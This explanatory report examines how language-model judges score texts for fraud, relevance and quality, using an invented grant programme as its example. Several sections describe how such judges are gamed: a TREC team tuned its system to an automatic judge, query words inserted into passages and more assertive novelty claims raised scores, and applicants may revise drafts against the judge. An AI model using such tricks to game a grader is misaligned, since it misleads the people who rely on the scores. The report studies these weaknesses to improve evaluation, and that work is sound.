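Here *s*(*x*) is the new text's score and *n* is the number of legitimate texts in the comparison set. Suppose the programme has 499 applications it knows are honest, and four of them score at least as high as a new one. Then *p* is 5/500, or 0.01. This means that a score this high is rare among honest applications, not that the new application has a 1% chance of being honest. If the programme flags applications only when *p* is at most 0.01, it should flag no more than 1% of honest ones on average.

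The guarantee holds only if new honest applications resemble those in the comparison set. A smaller model trained to detect phishing had a false positive rate of 2.1% instead of 1% when it was calibrated on one collection of legitimate emails and tested on another. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate texts. In their test, 71.3% of the bad emails were spam, so the results apply more to unwanted email in general than to phishing.

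The method cannot improve a poor set of scores. For GPT-4o, which used ten different scores, it reduced the false positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Repeated calls can also help with setting a threshold because they fill the gaps between scores.

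### The cases nobody checks

In the invented example, staff would investigate the 575 flagged applications, confirm 80 frauds and clear 495 applicants. The 20 frauds that the judge missed would be archived as honest applications. The programme's records would then list only 80 frauds, all caught by the judge.

These records would also distort later tests. If a new judge flagged ten frauds that the old one had missed, a comparison with the archive would count them as false alarms. A judge trained on the archive would learn to ignore such cases.

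The remedy is to investigate some unflagged applications too, but a small random sample may contain no frauds. The 9,425 unflagged applications contain 20 frauds, so a sample of 500 would contain about one on average and would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. The programme could instead check one in ten of the applications just below the cut-off and one in fifty of the rest. To estimate how many frauds it has missed, it would count each fraud found in the first group as ten and each found in the second as fifty.

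Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic looked for what the company's safety classifiers missed. They had a model score a random sample of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for concern, whether or not a classifier had flagged them, and grouped the conversations by topic. A topic's average concern score correlated at 0.71 with its share of flagged conversations. Topics with high scores but few flags pointed to gaps in the classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example.

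This search treated the model's concern scores as the truth. It could reveal cases where the model and the classifiers disagreed, but not harm that both missed. People investigating a sample could find such harm, although a skilled forger may still deceive them.

Records of honest applicants can also be unrepresentative. Bista and colleagues note that emails confirmed as legitimate come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations, each of which selects a particular kind of email. If the grant programme calibrated only on the 495 applicants that staff had cleared, all of whom had scored above the old cut-off, it would set the new cut-off much too high and miss more fraud.

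### Dialect, language and unusual topics

The clearest evidence of bias against particular ways of writing comes from toxicity classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained for that one task. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in Standard American English. A single threshold for everyone therefore flags text in African American English more often, even though the rule looks neutral.

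The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes similar earlier results. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, and all five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English. The human labels may be part of the cause. The review cites a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A judge that agrees closely with such raters would share their bias.

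Faisal and colleagues had three small language models rate toxicity in 60 varieties of ten languages, and found that dialect had little effect on accuracy. Consistency, which they measured as 100% minus the average gap in accuracy between the standard variety and its dialects, averaged 96%. Agreement with the human labels was a bigger problem, at only 49%.

However, equal accuracy does not rule out bias. If a judge matched the human score on 49% of statements in both varieties, but its wrong scores were too low for the standard variety and too high for the dialect, it would still get a perfect consistency score. Most of the dialect texts came from translation software or rules for converting standard text, so they may lack features of real dialect writing.

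Language can affect false alarms about phishing. Hasan and colleagues translated emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and measured how often models flagged legitimate ones:

| Model | English | Average of the translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Each language had 170 legitimate emails. Awkward machine translation may itself have looked suspicious, so the result does not show how the models would treat emails that people wrote in those languages.

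No study here measures whether non-native English raises suspicion of fraud, but what the models were given makes this plausible. One prompt that Hasan and colleagues used lists grammatical or stylistic irregularities among the signs of phishing, and the systems in Malik and colleagues' study received a count of spelling errors. An honest applicant writing in a second language could show the same signs. The related risk that detectors mistake non-native writing for AI text depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native essays in Czech were less predictable to a language model than native ones, the opposite of the pattern in English.

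Unusual topics can cause false alarms too. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. The general-purpose model did better in these cases, and its low concern scores drew attention to the classifiers' mistakes.

The grant programme can test its judge with pairs of honest applications that differ only in how they are written. Staff could take 100 applications with real partners and have fluent second-language writers rewrite them without changing any facts. If the judge flags 5 of the originals and 15 of the rewritten versions, the language is raising the score. Removing grammar from the list of warning signs might help, and staff could check this by scoring the same pairs again.

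## Relevance scores

Unlike suspicion, relevance is a relation between a text and a stated need. A text can be relevant because it is on the same topic or because it is useful for the stated aim. Suppose a grant call is for ways to shorten waiting times for city buses. A history of bus tickets is on the topic but doesn't help with the aim, while a new method for scheduling hospital porters might shorten the waits even though it never mentions buses. The grant programme's field description, "Fit with the text of the call", doesn't specify which of them should score higher.

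Researchers who test search engines have had to judge relevance for decades, mostly at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run every year since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the procedure. Teams run their search systems on the same documents and the same set of information needs, called topics. NIST pools the top results from all the systems, and the person who wrote each topic reads the pooled documents and labels them. For a typical set of tasks, this takes six people two to four weeks. The labels then serve as the answer key for scoring every system.

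Many of these labels are graded. TREC's tests on short passages use four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but does not answer the query |
| 2 | It has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material |
| 3 | It is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer |

The step from 1 to 2 separates topical relevance from usefulness, and researchers who need a yes-or-no label usually split the scale there.

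### The Bing method and UMBRELA

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, explain how they designed the prompt and tested it on TREC data.

The prompt starts with a three-point scale and tells the model to imagine writing a report on the topic. A page gets 1 if the model would use anything from it, 2 if the page is mainly about the topic or contains vital information, and 0 otherwise. Next comes the query, such as "hubble telescope achievements", optionally with a fuller account of the need. For this query, the account explains that scientific achievements count but that pages only about faults and repairs don't. After the text of the page, the prompt asks the model to consider what the searcher intended, score how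 well the content matches that intent (M), score how trustworthy the page is (T), and weigh these into an overall score (O). The output is a small record:

```
{"M": 2, "T": 1, "O": 1}
```

The model writes M and T first, so both can influence O.

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method as open-source software in *UMBRELA*, using GPT-4o and the four grades above. Their prompt lists the same steps but asks only for the final score, without reasoning, so a model that doesn't reason separately has nowhere to write the intermediate scores.

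Thomas and colleagues tried 32 versions of their prompt on 3,000 pairs of topics and documents. They measured agreement with the TREC labels using Cohen's kappa, which, unlike weighted kappa, treats all mismatches alike. When they distinguished only relevant from not relevant, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for the intermediate scores raised it by 0.21 on average, and explaining what should count as relevant raised it by 0.06. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered it by 0.04, and asking it to simulate five raters lowered it by 0.13. For comparison, two groups of trained people who labelled other TREC documents had a kappa of 0.52.

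Rewording the best prompt in 42 ways, without changing its design, produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. No feature of the wordings explained which ones did well, but choosing the best one by experiment was fairly reliable. In 989 of 1,000 random splits of the documents, the wording that did best on one half also beat the original prompt on the other.

At Bing, the reference labels came from people judging the results of their own searches. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate against these labels than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers.

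### Agreement on labels and on systems

These early results used models that are now several generations old, but later evaluations show the same pattern. Judges match individual human labels only moderately well, yet their labels put search systems in nearly the same order as human labels do. Researchers usually compare the two orders with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here *n* is the number of systems, *C* is the number of pairs of systems that have the same order under both sets of labels, and *D* is the number that have opposite orders. A tau of 0.90 means 95% of the pairs are in the same order.

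Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used UMBRELA during TREC 2024 on 77 sets of results from 19 teams. For 27 topics, they also had labels that NIST's assessors produced without help from a model.

In 2025, TREC replaced the short queries with needs of two or three sentences, and the grades with a scale from 0 to 4 that counts how many parts of the need a passage covers. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, combined the labels of five models to score the search systems. They also invited teams to submit relevance labels of their own. The table shows the agreement with people in each evaluation:

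| Evaluation | Individual labels (kappa) | Order of systems on one topic (average tau) | Order of systems over all topics (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019–2023 | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| TREC 2024 | – | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| TREC 2025 | 0.21 (best submission) | – | about 0.92 |

The last figure comes from the published scores of 46 systems under both sets of labels. The same two systems came first and second in both rankings, but the system ranked fourth under human labels came eighth under the other set.

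The best set of labels in 2025 matched 34% of the human labels exactly. Two other submissions matched 32%, but their kappa was about zero, so they did no better than chance. A submission by GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.19, close to the best, but raw agreement would have ranked it far too low because it matched only 21% of the human labels.

Rankings of systems don't always agree so well. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports results from a TREC 2025 track on helping readers assess the news, where a judge checked the systems' output against written rubrics. Tau was 0.87 on one task and 0.68 on the other. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of searches in Brazilian Portuguese, models labelled documents too generously. Their labels were good enough to compare systems on measures that account for where relevant results appear, but not on the share of the top ten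 results that are relevant. Asking the judge for a rationale made the rankings more stable but did not make the labels less generous.

Language models often give generous labels. In the TREC 2024 study, UMBRELA and the assessors both gave the top grade to 263 passages, and UMBRELA gave it to another 384 that the assessors graded one level lower. Some disagreements were about how to interpret the request. One person had asked how to dispose of electronic devices, and UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page about recycling batteries and light bulbs, while the assessor gave it 0. People also make doubtful judgements. In the earlier tests, an assessor gave the top grade to a description of the Thai flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people.

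### Why the order can be right when the labels are not

Suppose 60% of System A's results are relevant and 50% of System B's. A judge accepts 80% of the relevant results and wrongly accepts 30% of the others. If half of all results are relevant, its kappa is only 0.50. (The figures are invented.) The share of a system's results that the judge accepts is, on average,

$$m=F+(R-F)\,p$$

where *p* is the share that is truly relevant, *R* is the judge's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The judge accepts 60% of A's results and 55% of B's. The gap is half its true size, but A is still ahead.

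Chance errors shrink as the number of results grows. With 20 results for a single topic, each system's share has a typical error of about 11 points, which can easily hide a 5-point gap between systems. Over 27 topics, the error falls to about 2 points if the judge's mistakes are independent. This explains why agreement at TREC 2024 was much lower for single topics than for all topics together.

However, the formula preserves the order only if *R* and *F* are the same for every system. If System B's irrelevant results are of a kind this judge tends to accept, the judge might accept 50% of them. B's share would then be 65%, putting it ahead of A. Adding more topics would not correct the ranking, but would make it look more certain.

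The grant programme can't rely on averaging either, because it decides on single applications. The figure that applies to it is the agreement on individual labels. The agreement on systems would be a better guide if the programme only wanted to know whether this year's applications fit their call better than last year's fit theirs.

### The dispute over replacing human labels

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that UMBRELA's labels can replace human ones for comparing systems in evaluations like TREC. Soboroff, a co-author, had argued against this in his own article. In his view, retrieving documents and evaluating the results are the same problem, since both consist of predicting which documents are relevant. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) puts this idea into practice by using software built to reorder search results to judge relevance.

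Soboroff objects because no system can appear better than the answer key used to score it. If a system finds a relevant document that the key marks as irrelevant, it loses points. Human labels impose the same limit, but search engines exist to serve people, so matching human judgement is a sensible goal. When a model writes the key, the limit drops to what that model can do. Many of the systems under test may already contain the same model, and a better model released later would score worse wherever it corrected the old one's mistakes.

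Clarke and Dietz (2024) reexamined the TREC 2024 data in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that weak systems inflate the overall tau of 0.89 because any judge can tell them from strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau was 0.51, so the LLM and human labels disagreed about which system was better in 24% of pairs. That is a serious weakness for researchers, who usually want to know whether a new method beats the best existing one.

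One team designed an entry to TREC 2024 to exploit an automatic judge. The team pooled results from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and sorted them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. The entry ranked fifth under the automatic judge, UMBRELA, and 28th under human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing something similar by reordering every system's results by UMBRELA's labels and scoring the new lists with those same labels. Tau among the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

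In the simulation, reordering by UMBRELA's labels also consistently improved the systems according to the human labels, so UMBRELA's labels do carry information about relevance. The problem arises when the same labels are used both to build a ranking and to grade it.

In defence of model judges, Thomas and colleagues also point out that human labellers who didn't do the search themselves often misunderstand what the searcher wanted, and collecting more labels from them doesn't fix that. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which warns about circularity, also suggests two ways to avoid it. The judge might be too expensive to run as a search engine, or it might have information that the search systems lack. Soboroff accepts the second exception, for instance when the judge has learned from human labels on the same topics. The first weakens as models get cheaper,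 and it never applied to reordering a short list of results.

The low agreement among the best systems is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. NIST could not afford to have a second person label the same topics in 2024, so nobody knows how often two people would have disagreed about the top 20. Clarke and Dietz concede that some of the differences could be noise, since people labelled only 27 topics.

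Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested the circularity more directly. They took the top 100 passages from a keyword search and had several language models reorder them. They also built an ideal order from the human labels. Then they scored every list with human labels and with labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reward lists that put the most relevant passages at the top:

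| List | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Reordered by RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Reordered by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the ideal list below both reordered lists. The effect extends beyond the Gemini family, since RankT5 is built on T5, an older model. But T5 also comes from Google, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect holds for rankers built on other companies' models. Random errors in the judge's labels can't explain the effect, because by the formula above they would still leave the ideal list with the highest score. The judge and the rankers must therefore differ from the human labels in similar ways.

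Balog and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and call this a bias. The experiment can't rule out that the models sometimes agreed on the right answer when the assessor was wrong, as with the Thai flag. But it does show that a judge's approval is weak evidence for a system that another language model has tuned. Balog and colleagues recommend using model judges to make better use of human assessors' time, not to replace them. They also found no sign that the judge preferred passages that a model had rewritten.

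Grant applicants can create the same circularity. If they guess which model the programme uses, they can have it score their drafts against the call and revise until the score is high, much as the team at TREC 2024 did. Relevance scores would then rise from round to round, and only human readers could tell whether the applications had become more relevant.

### Words copied from the query

Repeating the words of the query can raise a passage's relevance score. Soboroff describes an experiment in which Alaofi and colleagues (2024) examined passages that models had labelled relevant but TREC's assessors had not. Many of these passages contained words from the query, which suggests that the models sometimes responded more to vocabulary than to meaning.

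Alaofi and colleagues also tested this directly by inserting query words at random positions in irrelevant passages. Most of the models then accepted some of those passages as relevant, according to Balog and colleagues. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) still lists this among the known weaknesses of model judges. The experiment dates from 2024, and current models may be harder to fool. However, inserting words at random is crude, and an applicant would work them into fluent sentences.

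Applicants, including honest ones, have good reason to use the call's key terms. The programme could take 50 applications that staff consider irrelevant and add a sentence to each that uses those terms without changing the project. It should also make a second version of each with a neutral sentence of the same length, since any added text might change the score. If only the key terms raise the scores, the judge's scores depend partly on vocabulary, regardless of the project's relevance.

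### Scoring against a grant call

A grant call is usually a page of criteria, so it expresses a different kind of need from a five-word query. The 2025 TREC evaluation is the closest comparison. One of its topics was the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training. Models split each topic into at most ten simpler parts, and people checked the list. A passage scored 2 for covering one part, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. The model judges were prompted to count a part only if the passage covered it in detail, which should also make copied keywords less effective.

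Giving the judge a list of parts did not reliably improve its labels. Judging by the names of the submissions, the list raised gpt-oss-120b's kappa from 0.16 to 0.21 with medium reasoning but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.12 with high reasoning. The organisers' prompt may have reduced agreement by telling the judges to subtract one or two grades for irrelevant material, a rule that does not appear in the description of the human assessors' scale. The grant programme should leave such a rule out, because an application always contains material that the call didn't ask for, such as the institution's history.

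A more serious drawback of counting criteria is that an off-topic project can outscore a relevant one. Suppose the four criteria for the call on bus waiting times are that a project shortens the waits, works in at least two cities, publishes its data and involves early-career researchers. A coral reef project with laboratories in two cities, open data and several doctoral students meets three of them and gets a 3. A project that would halve the waits in one city but meets none of the other criteria gets a 2.

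*Still Fresh?* (2026) uses an even looser rule for long programming questions: a document counts as relevant if it supports at least one piece of the answer. This suits a search engine, because the user can combine several documents into an answer, but a grant application has to meet the call by itself.

The programme could therefore replace the single relevance score with one field per criterion, scored 0 if the application doesn't mention the criterion, 1 if it only mentions it and 2 if it explains how the project will meet it. Ordinary software can then combine the fields using a rule staff have written down, for example that an application counts as relevant only if it scores 2 on waiting times. When an applicant objects, staff can find the criterion that lowered the score and check its score against the application. They would still need to compare the judge's scores with their own on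 each criterion, because a judge that reliably recognises open data may score projects much too highly on whether they would shorten bus waiting times.

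## Quality scores

A grant call sets out what is relevant, but no document settles how good an application is. Quality combines at least four things: the soundness of the work, the craft of the writing, originality, and fitness for its purpose. Competent readers can agree on all four and still rank two applications differently. In this invented example, two reviewers give the same marks out of 10, but one weights the marks equally and the other puts half the weight on originality:

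| | Soundness | Writing | Originality | Fitness | Equal weights | Half on originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Application B | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

Neither reviewer has made a mistake. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) point out that scholars can see different values in the same research, or different needs in science and society. The programme has to choose the weights itself because they can't be determined by measurement.

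Other disagreements come from human error. The company No More Marking assesses school writing with both human and AI judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* that most of the big disagreements between its human and AI judges come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting.

The programme can find out whether reviewers disagree because of mistakes or different standards by asking them to score each component separately and then discuss the largest gaps. A reviewer who overlooked a page of the budget will change the score after seeing it, while one who cares more about originality will not. Averaging over many reviewers reduces the effect of mistakes, but if the reviewers hold different standards, the average is a compromise that may match nobody's view.

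### Research papers on a four-star scale

Mike Thelwall and colleagues have produced the largest body of evidence on quality scores. They mostly use journal articles from REF 2021, the UK's national research assessment, whose assessors gave each article between one and four stars for rigour, originality and significance. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) caution that an article may have no true score, meaning one that almost all experts would accept.

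The model usually receives the assessors' official instructions and an article's title and abstract, but not its full text. The REF deleted the scores of individual articles, so the researchers use the submitting department's average score instead. This tends to weaken the correlations, because a department's best and worst articles get the same reference score.

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall, 2024) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on up to 200 articles in each of 34 fields. The rank correlation between its scores and departmental averages was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, but 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. Differences in how the model scores topics may explain the result for clinical medicine. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites a comparison in which ChatGPT scored theoretical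 biology relatively high and studies with patients relatively low. Even so, Thelwall and Yang report that ChatGPT's scores match departmental averages better than citation rates do in most fields.

The stars themselves are often wrong, because models give almost everything three. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), one run of Gemma 3 27B gave three stars to 2,643 of 2,780 articles, two stars to 102 and four stars to 35. The same study uses a made-up example to explain why averaging repeated scores helps anyway:

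| Article | Human score | Five model scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

All four averages round to three stars, so only B gets the right grade. But the averages put the articles in the right order, because the model occasionally answers two or four, and how often it does so reflects the probability it gives to a lower or higher grade.

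Averaging repeated scores helps little if they hardly vary. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), averaging five runs raised Gemma's correlations by 0.1% to 2%, and Gemini's by 8%. Scores vary more when the same request is worded in several ways, and the study of prompts recommends this for all the models it tested.

Thelwall and Yang also asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to state the percentage chance of each grade. Over 96,800 articles, averages based on these percentages gave substantially worse rankings than ordinary scores did, while averages based on the model's token probabilities gave slightly better ones. A schema with one percentage field per grade would therefore be a poor substitute for repeated calls.

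### Judging a paper from its abstract

A model that has read only the abstract can't check the methods or the data, so it can only predict how experts would rate a paper with that abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues had three models score 58 articles from a university department that had already rated them internally. Each model scored each article 30 times from the title and abstract, and 30 times from versions of the full text. The scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, and no type of input was consistently best. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess the score rather than evaluate the work. With only 58 articles, the study could have missed a benefit from the full text.

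The models' written reports support that conclusion. One report on an abstract included a request for details of the sample and data analysis that were in the full paper. The department's reviewers drew more on knowledge of the field. One reviewer thought a study's results were useful only where it was done, while Gemini's report described the study's "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models treat every topic as important and rely on what authors write about their own work, and authors rarely admit that a study matters little.

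Models can miss much worse problems. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a test in which Thelwall's team gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that made controversial claims. ChatGPT assessed each article 30 times and did not flag these problems.

Guessing the articles' quality from their abstracts may work partly because peer reviewers had already checked the abstracts' claims. Grant applications have not had this check, so the correlations for published articles are weak evidence that a model can rank applications, even if it reads them in full.

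### Models and expert readers

Results for essays and stories depend on who the readers are and how researchers define agreement. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who sell AI assessment to schools, report that two people agree on which of two pieces of children's creative writing is better about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. The AI scores also rise with the children's age, as expected.

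They take this as evidence that the AI judges writing by the same qualities people do, but their figures don't fully rule out that it measures only length. If older children write longer pieces, and better pieces tend to be longer, scores based only on word count would agree with people's judgments fairly often and would also rise with age.

A model can even agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts per pair. GPT-5.5's verdict matched 68% of the experts' choices, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. This doesn't make the model a better judge than the experts, because individual experts sometimes depart from the majority view. If each expert independently prefers the more popular report with a probability of 0.7, two experts agree 58% of the time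 (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the popular report agrees with 70% of them. By the same arithmetic, No More Marking's AI judges could in principle exceed the 85% agreement between people and reach up to 92%.

Discrepancies are larger for university essays. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The models' overall marks were often broadly similar to the human ones, but were generally higher and covered a narrower range. Compared with the human marks, the models' marks were higher for weak essays and lower for strong ones. Only one academic had marked each essay, so chance errors in the human marks probably explain part of this pattern, as in the essay audit.

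Readers also differ in what they value. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares studies of creative writing that reached opposite conclusions. In two, average readers preferred AI texts to human ones, including texts by top writers. In two others, literary experts preferred texts by professional writers. The paper treats these differences as meaningful rather than noise, and finds that a group of mostly lay readers prioritized rich language and accessibility. A programme that checks its judge against lay readers could therefore approve one that its experts would reject.

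Readers who agree on an essay's total score may still disagree on individual criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three people scored Korean essays by students and four language models. All three gave each model an average total 9 to 31 points higher than the students'. But they agreed less on creativity and natural phrasing than on the total. The programme should therefore check agreement on each criterion that matters.

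### Scoring one text or choosing between two

No More Marking's judges don't assign marks directly. In comparative judgement, as No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains, a judge reads two texts and decides which is better overall, and an algorithm turns many such decisions into a scale. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text a value θ and assumes that

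$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

The software finds the values that best fit the decisions. A should win half the time if its value equals B's, and about 73% of the time if its value is one unit higher.

Asking a model to choose between texts, instead of scoring each one separately, avoids frequent ties and the effects of the numerical scale. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that models give generous scores because most answers seem strong in isolation.

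However, comparisons don't show whether either text is good enough. In a weak round, the best application would come first even if it didn't deserve funding. The programme could add anchor applications, which would also make rounds comparable.

Pairwise comparisons also require many calls. Three thousand applications form about 4.5 million pairs. Comparing each application with ten others requires 15,000 pairs, or 30,000 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset position bias. A judge can also choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no ranking is consistent with all three choices. The extra calls may bring no improvement over probability-weighted scores, as Licht and colleagues found.

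### Length

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias, because longer texts may contain more evidence or more careful argument. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, therefore checked whether length had the same relationship with expert scores. Using 99,277 articles, they correlated the number of words in an abstract with ChatGPT's scores and with departmental averages in each field:

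| | Longer abstracts score higher | Longer abstracts score lower | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 fields | 7 fields | 5 fields |
| Departmental averages | 3 fields | 12 fields | 19 fields |

The correlation between abstract length and ChatGPT's scores varied by field. It was 0.22 in history but −0.31 in clinical medicine, where many journals require structured abstracts with strict word limits. A single penalty for length would therefore make some fields' scores worse.

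Departmental averages obscure differences between articles, which could make the relationship between the experts' scores and length look weaker than it is. Averaging can't explain why the direction of the relationship so often differed, unless departments that write long abstracts differ in other ways.

Some researchers use regression to estimate the effect of length at a given level of quality:

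$$J=a+bP+cL+\text{error}$$

*J* is the judge's score, *P* the panel's score and *L* the length. Either a length bias in the judge or errors in the panel's scores can make *c* positive. As an invented example, suppose a judge measures quality perfectly and ignores length, length and quality correlate at 0.5, and half the variance in the panel's scores is error. With all variables measured in standard deviations, *c* would still be 0.29, because length predicts some of the differences in quality that the panel's scores miss.

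An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the length but not the content. For example, an editor could cut repetition from an application without removing any fact or argument. If the score drops, the judge is rewarding length, since the shorter version is at least as good.

### Polish, formatting and confident claims

Style, like length, may bias the scores. In Thelwall's study of topics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The word "we" appeared in 55.5% of abstracts with above-median scores and 39.1% of those with below-median scores. "Objectives", often a heading in structured abstracts, appeared in 2.5% of the above-median group and 8.0% of the below-median group. These differences don't prove bias, because laboratory studies and patient surveys use different styles and may also differ in quality.

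Comparing two models can reveal bias without human scores. Gemma 3 27B scored machine-learning research higher, relative to other articles, than GPT-OSS-120B did. If the correct scores are the same for both models, at least one is biased, although the comparison doesn't show which.

Abstracts that claim novelty also tend to score higher. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched abstracts for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach". Abstracts containing at least one scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average, depending on the broad subject area. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. Researchers have good reason to describe original work as original, so the higher scores could be partly or wholly correct.

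Editing experiments are more informative. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 machine-learning conference submissions to make the novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five models then reviewed them. Assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious ones lower, although the effect varied by model. In another experiment, with more than 500 preprints, changing the presentation but not the methods or results raised AI review scores.

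These results make Christodoulou's confidence about school writing look premature. She has tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and found none that would work. Children's essays may be harder to manipulate than research papers, but systematically editing texts is a stronger test than trying to think of a trick.

A language model judge that responds to claims of novelty may still overlook actual novelty. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, in which GPT-4o compared pairs of proposals and chose which to fund. Human decision-makers were more likely to fund proposals that reviewers had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not.

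Polished writing is also becoming less useful to human reviewers as a sign of quality. Bulla and Mikula (2026) report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of the proposals they studied now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They argue that with AI-assisted writing, a proposal's form no longer reflects its scientific substance. A judge that rewards good presentation would then do little to distinguish between proposals.

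### Preference for the judge's own output

If a model often prefers its own answers to other models', its answers may simply be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

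Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, in both orders. It also judged pairs of equal answers by other models, in which the researchers had designated one answer as the target. The measure of self-preference is

$$\beta=\rho_{\text{own}}-\rho_{\text{other}}$$

where ρ<sub>own</sub> is the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times, and ρ<sub>other</sub> is the share in which it picked the target both times. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. These are four of them:

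| Model | Own answer | Target by another model | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Llama-3.2-3B hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders, so its choices depended almost entirely on position. Its near-zero score is therefore not evidence of fairness.

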